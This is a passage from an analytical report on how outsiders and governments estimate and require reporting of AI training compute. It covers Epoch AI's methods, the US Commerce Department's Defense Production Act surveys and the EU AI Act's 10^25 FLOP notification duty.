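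For many closed models, Epoch had too little information to use either method, so it estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then found the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. This method assumes that the closed model's developer gets about as much performance out of each operation as the developers of the other models do. A developer with better algorithms will seem to have used more compute than it did.

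Epoch does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because these models do extra computation while they answer, so their scores reflect more than their training. Most leading models now work this way, so the method is much less useful at the frontier. Epoch also tells analysts to leave estimates made this way out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the estimates come from those scores.

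### How wide the error ranges are

Epoch attaches one of three confidence grades to each entry. Since June 2024, as Epoch AI's *Changelog* records, each grade has stood for a 90% interval, meaning a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The ranges are wide:

| Grade | 90% range | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 |
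| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 |

Even the best grade leaves open whether this model is above the European threshold of 10^25. (The grade describes the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure is sometimes better than its grade.)

Epoch AI grades an estimate as Confident if it had to guess only utilisation, on the grounds that language models typically achieve 30–50%. That range looks optimistic, since EngGPT2 averaged 21% in pre-training and less than 10% in post-training, and Epoch itself assumes 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning in a separate analysis. If a run achieved 10% and the analyst assumed 40%, the estimate would be four times too high and outside the Confident range.

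Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses slightly different labels. Of its 33 models, nine have high-precision estimates, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure, and Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. If all 33 belong on the list, the true count was between 33 and 55, excluding any models Epoch had not heard of.

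### Grok 4, step by step

Costa found no compute value for any closed model from 2026, so the worked example here is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A year later, Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The starting point is Grok 3, its predecessor. Epoch put that model at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, using the training time, the available hardware and statements from xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. The next step is to allow for the additional training that Grok 4 received. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported xAI's statement that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. But a multiple is little help without the amount it multiplies. Suppose that both models had the same pre-training, and that the 4.6 × 10^26 includes Grok 3's reinforcement learning. The total for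 Grok 4 then depends on how large that first round was:

| Grok 3's reinforcement learning, as a share of its pre-training | Total for Grok 4 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 8.4 × 10^26 |
| 20% | 1.15 × 10^27 |

Epoch's total agrees with the 1% case. That share for post-training is defensible because, until recently, developers spent about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). By the time of Grok 3, though, new techniques had made post-training much more worthwhile. The choice of post-training share changes the estimate by more than a factor of two and is probably the largest source of uncertainty.

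The total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP can be partly checked against chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100 chips. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989.4 TFLOP/s, those hours would give at most 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so reaching the total would require 57% utilisation, which is implausibly high. With 8-bit numbers, the peak doubles to 1,979 TFLOP/s and the required utilisation falls to 29%. Epoch believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, so the two figures are compatible. They are not independent, because both are based largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch calls "often vague".

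Outside estimates for the same run can differ widely. Epoch estimates from the chip-hours that training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts the emissions at 72,816 tons, less than half of Epoch's figure. The gap could come from different assumptions about the power supply as well as different estimates of the compute.

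### Tests against known answers

Epoch has published a validation of the benchmark method. It took models whose compute was known, hid each one's value in turn, and estimated it from the rest. It also hid the whole Llama 3 family at once, which is a harder test because close relatives can no longer help. The last column here divides the estimate by the true value:

| Hidden model | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Ratio |
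|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

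The average error is a factor of 2.2, and Epoch gives a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is good for a method that uses only test scores, but not good enough to administer a threshold. Two of the seven estimates are on the wrong side of the European threshold of 10^25, and both are for models that were below it.

All the models in the table are open-weight, but Epoch needs the method for closed ones. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's algorithms were twice as efficient as those behind the open models, estimates for their models would be about double the true figures, and this validation would not reveal the error.

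A better test would be a closed model whose training compute outsiders had estimated before its developer published the total, but such cases are hard to find. Of the closed models on Epoch's mid-2025 list, only Inflection-2 has a total taken directly from the developer, so there is no Epoch estimate to compare with it. Epoch's figure for Llama 3.1 405B equals the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta published, but Epoch calculated it from the model's parameter count and dataset size. The match therefore tests the formula, not how well outsiders can estimate compute when those inputs are undisclosed.

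Inflection provided indirect evidence on GPT-4 when it said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as its predecessor, Inflection-2, which used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch's own estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% below that minimum. The agreement is encouraging, but Inflection was a competitor of OpenAI and may also have relied on an outside estimate.

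The estimates for GPT-4.5 agree less well. The estimate from benchmark scores was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. For a later study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and other evidence that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges is about 185 million chip-hours, which at 16-bit speed and 30% utilisation comes to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That is three times the benchmark estimate, which is below 10^26. The smallest cluster and shortest run would still give 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the benchmark estimate.

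Comparisons of total chip numbers come out closer:

| Quantity | Outside estimate | Comparison figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, training FLOP | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI's chips, start of 2025 | 500,000 | 384,000 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia Hopper chips sold by October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.1 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 |

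The 500,000 figure is an Epoch analyst's estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and Epoch later calculated the 384,000 figure from OpenAI's published power use. Part of the gap may come from a slight difference in units, because Epoch converted older and weaker chips into H100 equivalents for the later figure.

The comparison figures for the Hopper and Blackwell generations come from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its chip-sales data, shows that Epoch took Huang's disclosure into account when it set some of the prices in its model, so the close match for Hopper is not an independent test of the model.

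### Counting chips from revenue and from orbit

Total computing capacity is easier to estimate than the compute behind one model, because chips are expensive and data centres are large. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter, and Epoch AI divides this by estimated prices to get the number of chips. For Google's own chips, Epoch starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

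Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that companies had bought or received more than 15 million H100-equivalents in total, and describes the dataset as the most complete public picture of the world's AI compute. By October 2026, the capacity sold each quarter was doubling every nine months.

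A separate dataset follows individual data centres. Its guide from Epoch AI, also titled *Methodology*, explains how to estimate the number of chips from a satellite image. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Analysts count the units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. Dividing that power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. Analysts often infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

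At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Where Epoch could compare its power estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure, although it had tuned the model on the same cases. It expects its estimates to be correct within a factor of 1.4 four times out of five. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify equipment. They once estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

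Epoch estimated this dataset's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The world total comes from Epoch's own chip-sales figures, so any error in them affects the share. Scaling up from the sites in the dataset could also misrepresent the rest, because most are in the United States and Epoch gives priority to the largest.

### Who uses the chips

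Knowing where the chips are does not settle who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and the contracts for particular data centres are often secret. Google and Meta own enormous numbers but use many of them for advertising, recommendations and other business. In May 2026 the author of an Epoch AI newsletter admitted to having no great estimate for each of the five best-resourced developers. Epoch published a set of estimates anyway four months later, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) is frank about where they come from. These are the figures for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

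| Developer | Estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own published power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company statements and a stock-market filing |

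The ranges are narrowest for the companies that have disclosed the most. SpaceXAI's parent had to describe its data centres to investors before it sold shares to the public, and the top of SpaceXAI's range is only 1.3 times the bottom. For Meta the ratio is 2.7, and Epoch describes its own assumption about Meta's internal split as "vibe-sy".

In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that its rival Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or a mistake in the memo could explain the difference between the two ratios.

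Even a perfect figure for a company's chips would reveal little about any one training run. If OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 ran for a year at 16-bit speed and 30% utilisation, it would perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations, more than 30 times Epoch AI's figure for training Grok 4. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses reported figures to divide OpenAI's compute in 2025 roughly equally between serving users and research and development. It also cites earlier work finding that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. Those proportions can shift from year to year, and observers outside a data centre cannot see whether its chips are being used to train a model or serve customers.

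### Forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) uses Epoch's database to forecast how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest much as they have been since 2010. The central forecast was about 10 models by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Less favourable assumptions about investment and the number of developers gave about 10 models for 2027 and 61 for 2030, while more favourable assumptions gave about 80 and 528.

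The forecast covers only publicly announced models that Epoch considers notable. This restriction has little effect near the frontier but excludes many models trained with less compute. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that likely exceeded 10^23 FLOP and counted only 156 of them as notable.

The forecast for 2027 comes due within weeks, but it will be hard to check because many of the closed models that might count toward it have no public compute figure. If Epoch finds 15 models above 10^26 FLOP, the forecast may have been too high, or half the models may be missing from the count.

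### Whether estimates can replace a survey

A government could reasonably question the need to compel companies to answer, since outsiders already publish free estimates. These estimates cover Chinese developers, which no American or European agency can easily survey, and they require no promise of confidentiality. They are also accurate enough for some purposes. The compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, so a threefold error moves a model about nine months along the trend, which hardly matters over a decade. Grok 4's estimated training compute also stays above 10^25 FLOP under any plausible assumption.

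Developers now publish fewer of the inputs needed to estimate the compute of individual models, and the benchmark method no longer works well. The usual reply that outside estimates depend on increasingly rare disclosures is therefore right about individual models, but much less true of chips and buildings. Nvidia still has to report its revenue, data centres still need permits, and SpaceX's 2026 filing provided new evidence. Securities law and local permit rules compel most of these disclosures, so outside estimates of total capacity show how much analysts can do with compulsory information collected for other reasons, but not that voluntary information is sufficient.

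The stronger reply is that outsiders cannot see how a company divides its chips between training, research and serving users. Better satellites would not show this division, and the existing figures come from leaks, investor documents and guesses. A compulsory survey would add most by asking for the division and for the chip-hours of the largest runs, and less by asking for the total number of chips. Even one year of accurate answers would let an agency measure the error in outside estimates, which nobody can now do for closed models.

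The US Commerce Department drew on outside estimates when it proposed in 2024 to make developers report their largest training runs. It cited Epoch's tracking to judge how many models exceeded its threshold. An agency has to start from some such list, but Epoch can track only models it knows about, so the department's count would also have missed any developer that had trained a very large model in secret.

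## The US Commerce Department's compulsory surveys of AI developers and chip buyers

The Commerce Department had already surveyed AI developers itself when it cited Epoch's tracking in September 2024. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers US export controls, sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models. This is the most direct attempt so far to use a survey power to get figures on frontier models, but the bureau has not published the results.

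Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, had told the department to collect two kinds of information. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, had to report their training activities, their security measures, who held the trained parameters, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Three days after the survey went out, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that developers would begin telling the government about their safety tests.

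An agency generally needs a law passed by Congress to make companies answer its questions. The bureau relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law dating from the Korean War. Section 705 lets the President demand information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence, and the President has delegated that power to the department. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explains that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off assessments of particular industries. One of these, in 1994, covered the artificial intelligence industry.

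### The proposed rule

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to follow the one-off survey with permanent reporting, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company would have to report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations. It would also have to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second if a network faster than 300 gigabits per second linked the machines. Both requirements would cover current activity and plans for the next six months. The order had set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the bureau left those models for a separate survey.

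The first notice was only an email. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the process then had fixed deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of a run or cluster above the threshold | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Answers to the bureau's questions | 30 days |
| Revised filing, if the first was incomplete | 14 days, repeated until complete |
| Answers to clarifying questions | 7 days, with extensions on request |
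| Confirmation of nothing to report | Each of the seven quarters after a notice |

The bureau's questions had to cover the topics in the order, which did not include the number of operations in a training run, but they could go beyond those topics. From the notice alone, the bureau would learn that a run had exceeded 10^26 operations but not by how much. A notice for a run of 1.1 × 10^26 would look the same as one for Grok 3, which Epoch puts at 4.6 × 10^26. The bureau would probably have asked for the exact number, but it planned to send the form and instructions to each company only after receiving its notice, so outsiders could not assess the questions in advance.

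The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a strangely wide range given that it had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. Perhaps the bureau could not determine the number from the survey, or was unwilling to reveal it. The bureau cited Epoch, not its own survey, to show that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The notice does not give the number of companies that received the January questionnaire or the number that replied.

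It does estimate that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the work. Shared among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. Each company would have about 80 hours for each quarterly report, which would have to cover security, ownership and testing as well as training. This is a small burden for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, but it may be too little time to produce good figures if the company has to reconstruct quantities it does not normally track.

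### What the definitions settled

Some of the bureau's definitions were more careful than those in most voluntary disclosures. A chip often multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step, which the bureau counted as two operations. Without this definition, two honest companies could have reported figures for the same computation that differed by a factor of two. The bureau also specified the cluster threshold "without sparsity", which excluded the doubled peak speeds on some data sheets. It defined training to include reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning, so a developer could not report pre-training alone.

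The cluster threshold still had a gap because it did not specify a number format. The threshold of 10^20 equals about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, but only about 51,000 at their 8-bit peak. A company with 70,000 H100s could therefore cite the manufacturer's data sheet to place its cluster either well below or well above the threshold.

The term "training run" was also unclear. The bureau defined it as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This includes both pre-training and reinforcement learning, but the definition does not say whether to add them together. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The developer must report the total of 1.2 × 10^26 if these count as one run, but neither stage is reportable if they count as two. Casper and colleagues warned about this kind of loose counting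 rule.

Experiments and failed runs raise a similar problem, because each might be far below 10^26 operations even if together they used more compute than the final model. For the much smaller Olmo 3 models, the final runs took about 11% of the project's chip-hours. A survey triggered by single large runs can identify the companies that matter, but the bureau would have to ask about everything else those companies ran to find out how much compute they use.

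### Who would have had to report

The bureau chose the recipients of the January survey, so a developer it had never heard of would not have received a questionnaire. Under the proposed rule, companies would have to come forward themselves. This would reduce coverage error if the missing companies are merely obscure, but it would do little about a company that wants to stay hidden.

Cluster reports could alert the bureau to some unreported training runs, since large runs need many chips, but a company could exceed the threshold for training runs on a cluster too small to report. A cluster of 40,000 H100s is below 10^20 operations per second in either number format. At 16-bit speed and 30% utilisation, it would complete 10^26 operations in about 97 days. The developer would still have to report the run, but if it didn't, the bureau would have no cluster report to alert it.

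The rule covered US citizens and permanent residents, people located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. It also covered universities and non-profit research centres. A company formed abroad was generally not covered, even if it rented its chips in the United States. The American owner of a large enough cluster would have had to report the cluster, but apparently nobody would have had to report the foreign customer's training run. The figures would have described American developers, and a world total would still have required estimates for China from other sources.

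### Checking for completeness but not accuracy

The rule had a procedure for incomplete answers but none for wrong ones. If a company left something out, the bureau would notify it and require a new filing within 14 days, as many times as necessary. A complete filing with a false or mistaken number would pass. The bureau could send clarifying questions, which a skilled analyst could use to check whether the two formulas for compute agreed, but the rule did not require this check or set out an audit.

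Repeated demands for completeness can make the data worse. If a developer has not tracked its utilisation and the bureau treats "not known" as incomplete, the developer has two weeks to supply a number and will probably guess. The bureau then has a full set of answers but cannot tell which are guesses. The Federal Register notice does not specify how the bureau would have treated "not known" as an answer.

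The bureau chose not to include an audit, although the law allowed one. Section 705 authorises the government to inspect a company's books, records, premises and property, to require it to keep records, and to take sworn testimony. The bureau could have checked a reported figure against the developer's scheduling logs and then against its cloud provider's invoices. An agency that surveys thousands of factories can inspect only a few, but here there were at most 15 companies, so the bureau could have visited all of them over a few years. The proposal did not rule out later inspections, but it gave companies no reason to expect them.

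The rule would incidentally have produced a second source for some figures. When a developer rents its chips, the owner of the cluster might have to report its capacity while the developer reports the training run. Suppose a cluster can perform 10^20 operations per second and one developer has all of it for 90 days. It can perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations, so a claim of 10^27 must be wrong. But a developer that wants to avoid the threshold will understate its compute, and the comparison is worse at catching that. If the developer reports 9 × 10^25, the implied utilisation is 12%, which is low but plausible, since Engineering Group achieved less than 10% in post-training EngGPT2.

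The bureau could also have compared companies' reports with their earlier plans. Because companies had to report plans as well as current activity, the bureau would normally have heard about a large run before it started. If a company reported plans for a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and then reported nothing further, the bureau could have asked what happened to that run. Plans change, so a mismatch would not have shown that anybody had lied, but it would have helped the bureau decide which logs to inspect first.

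### Secrecy and the missing results

Section 705 prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing confidential information collected under it, unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. This protects a company from its competitors, but it is weaker than a statistical agency's promise to use answers only for statistics. The bureau said it wanted the answers to decide whether the government should act, for example by stimulating the development of certain models or protecting them from theft. A developer answering the questionnaire therefore had to consider what the government might do with its reply, as it would with a regulatory report.

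Outsiders have nothing from the survey to examine. With so few respondents, even a published total could have revealed too much about individual companies. But the bureau could have published a blank questionnaire, the number of companies it contacted, the response rate and the share of filings it sent back as incomplete, all without revealing any company's compute. These would not have proved that the answers were accurate, but they would have let outsiders look for nonresponse and badly worded questions. The survey shows that the bureau could send AI developers a compulsory questionnaire, but it provides no public evidence on whether compulsion produces better figures than voluntary disclosure.

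### What companies and advocacy groups asked for

According to Bullock, none of the leading developers that commented on the proposed rule objected to compulsory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer questions, some changes to the definitions and secure handling of the replies. The request for more time is reasonable on grounds of accuracy, since an engineer with seven days to answer a clarifying question will look for the number that is easiest to find. Less frequent reports would hardly affect descriptions of a trend, but they would be a drawback for officials who want to know about a dangerous model before its release. At the growth rate of 4.6-fold a year that Epoch reports, the largest training runs roughly double in size in six months.

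OpenAI asked the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. These requests would have restricted the bureau, but they might also have improved its data. The bureau cannot add up the answers if it asks each company different questions, and a limit on how it could use the answers would have brought its promise to companies closer to a statistical agency's. However, a fixed questionnaire makes it harder to follow up on an unusual answer.

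*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended a voluntary channel for reports from individual employees and third parties, and a larger role for outside evaluators and civil society groups. An employee who knew about an unreported training run could then tell the bureau, giving it a source besides the company's official reply. Such a channel would be better at exposing omissions than at correcting numbers, because few employees know a project's total compute and those who come forward are not a representative sample.

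Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, opposed the rule altogether. It considered the requirements burdensome and a threat to proprietary business information. It also argued that the bureau was abusing a Korean War statute. Bullock summarises this argument as the view that the act is for emergencies and should not serve purposes unrelated to defence production. President George H. W. Bush had similarly objected in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on business owners and workers.

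Bullock answers that the act is broadly worded. Congress has expanded the act's definition of national defence to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used it for purposes far from weapons production. The act also doesn't say that a survey can happen only once. This reading of the text seems right, though a permanent reporting system would have been a new use of the power. Bullock thought that any lawsuit would probably have to come from one of the developers covered, and none seemed inclined to sue. The argument about burden is weaker, though that judgment relies on the bureau's own estimate of two months' work a year for a very large company.

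### Chip buyers who did not know

Another of the bureau's surveys from the same period did lead to published findings. The bureau asked companies that use mature-node chips, which are older types used in cars, appliances and military equipment, how far they depended on Chinese suppliers. In December 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department had found Chinese-made chips of this kind in about two-thirds of US products that contain chips, and that about half of the companies, including some in the defence industry, did not know where their chips came from.

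The government could fine those companies for ignoring the questionnaire, but it could not make them report what they did not know. A manufacturer typically buys a finished component from a supplier, which may have bought the chip from a distributor, and the identity of the factory that made the chip can be lost along the way. To identify the factory, the bureau would have to trace the chip back through the supply chain or require companies to start keeping records.

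With so many unknown answers, the true figure could lie anywhere in a wide range, even if every company replies. Suppose half of the companies in a survey know the origin of their chips, and two-thirds of those use Chinese ones. The true share of companies using Chinese chips is one-third if none of the others use them, and five-sixths if all of the others do. An agency that published only the two-thirds figure would be assuming that companies with poor records use Chinese chips at the same rate as companies with good ones.

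Frontier developers are better placed to answer, because they operate or rent their chips directly and pay for them by the hour. Their figures for chip-hours should be close to complete, but those for utilisation and the compute used on abandoned experiments are more doubtful. Some questions would have to go to a different company, since the owner of a rented cluster knows its theoretical maximum but may not know what a customer is training on it. The chip survey also shows why a questionnaire should accept "not known" as an answer. Because companies could say they did not know, the department learned something useful about supply chains that guesses would have hidden.

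### After the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the proposed rule, and quarterly reporting never began. The revocation removed the instruction to question AI developers but left section 705 unchanged, so a later president could issue a similar instruction without a new law. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the government instead set up a framework for testing models in 2026, but had still not released the framework's text in October.

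Section 705 is temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions of the act that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them. Congress has reauthorised the act at least 53 times since 1950 and has sometimes missed the deadline. Most of the act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress restored it in November until 30 January 2026. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the annual defence bill then extended it to September.

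The act was next due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a temporary spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it to 11 December. The President signed that law in early September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports. On 22 October, President Trump used another part of the act to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In November, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the bureau and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing organisations on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence. The announcement does not specify whether the recipients must answer.

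As of 5 December 2026, section 705 expires in six days unless Congress extends it again. Government funding runs out on the same date, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another short extension as one of the likelier outcomes for funding and other expiring programmes. A brief lapse is a bigger problem for a recurring survey than for a one-off survey, because it can leave a gap in the time series. If the bureau had adopted its 2024 rule, the notices due on 15 October 2025 would have fallen during the 2025 lapse, when its power to require them would have been doubtful at best.

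### Fines that cost less than answering

The maximum fine for refusing to supply information under section 705 is $10,000. The bureau estimates that the reports take each company about 330 hours a year, so the fine comes to about $30 for each hour of work avoided. A frontier developer pays the engineers and lawyers who would write its answers far more than that, so one fine would cost less than completing a year's reports.

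Companies have other reasons to comply. Bullock notes that failure to comply could bring criminal as well as civil penalties, and few executives would risk prosecution to save two months of someone's time. A developer also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that administers export controls. The small fine probably affects the quality of the answers more than whether companies answer. A company unwilling to refuse openly might still assign the survey to a junior employee and submit the answers without checking them.

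A bill in Congress would raise the maximum fine tenfold to $100,000, or about $300 per hour by the same arithmetic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would raise the maximum fine for breaking the confidentiality rule by the same amount, which might reassure companies that fear leaks. The bill would also prohibit the President from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, and it would extend the act to 30 September 2031. The five-year extension might do more for regular data collection than the larger fine, since the bureau could plan reports several years ahead.

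The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. None of the changes to section 705 that the research service describes would require an agency to check the answers it receives. A $100,000 fine would still be trivial for a frontier developer, and is a tenth of the maximum under California's transparency law.

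### A proposal to measure automated research

In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended that the administration consider using the same power again, by making developers report under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which contains section 705. It limited the proposal to cybersecurity and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This narrower scope would make the requirement easier to defend against the objection that the act is only for national defence, but the reporting would depend on the same expiring law.

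Americans for Responsible Innovation has also proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, in an October framework described by DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). The group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), sets out a confidential version of this requirement. Developers would file quarterly reports with the federal government on how far they had automated their own research and development, and would report important changes within four business days. The aim is to warn officials if AI-driven research starts to move faster than the government can revise its safety standards.

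The blueprint improves on the 2024 rule in its handling of accuracy. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the disclosures to centre on "auditable metrics", and the blueprint has accredited private verifiers carry out examinations directed by the government. Developers would choose their verifiers, but the government would assign the audits. If those audits covered the quarterly figures, a developer filling in the form would know that someone might later check its answers against its records.

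Deciding what to count is the harder problem because the share of research that AI performs, unlike training compute, depends on how one divides up the work. An AI system might write 90% of a developer's code while people still choose every experiment. One company could report that as 90% automation and another as very little. An auditor could confirm that each had followed its own definition, but the two figures would not be comparable. The government would have to choose the metrics itself, such as the compute that AI agents use for research or the number of experiments that start without a person's approval. Developers could then begin logging them before the first report was due.

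## Legal duties to report training compute in the European Union and US states

The European Union already requires the kind of reporting that the US Commerce Department only proposed. Under the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, when the model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it. The figure a company must report depends heavily on which operations it has to count.

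### Notifying the Commission

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable of its day. Its developer must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training begins, since they reserve chips well before a large run, and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. Developers whose estimate is under the threshold must keep monitoring the model's compute.

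The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer estimated it. The exact number can matter even above the 10^25 threshold. A developer may argue that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold when it decides, so a figure of 1.1 × 10^25 would help the developer's case more than 2.6 × 10^25.

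A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model above it normally qualifies if it generates language, or makes images or video from text, and its developer must then keep technical documentation. Soofi S, at 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, exceeds this threshold, but EngGPT2, at 5.7 × 10^22, does not. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they fall into the higher category.

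Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. This deadline probably applies to most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, so the Commission may still lack figures for the models that outsiders have studied most closely.

The guidelines are not binding on developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and few developers will want to be the first to contest them in court.

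### Which operations count

The European Commission applies the 10^25 threshold to cumulative training compute. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model from the start of pre-training onwards as work on the same model, so the developer must add the compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning together. The US proposal left unclear whether developers had to do this.

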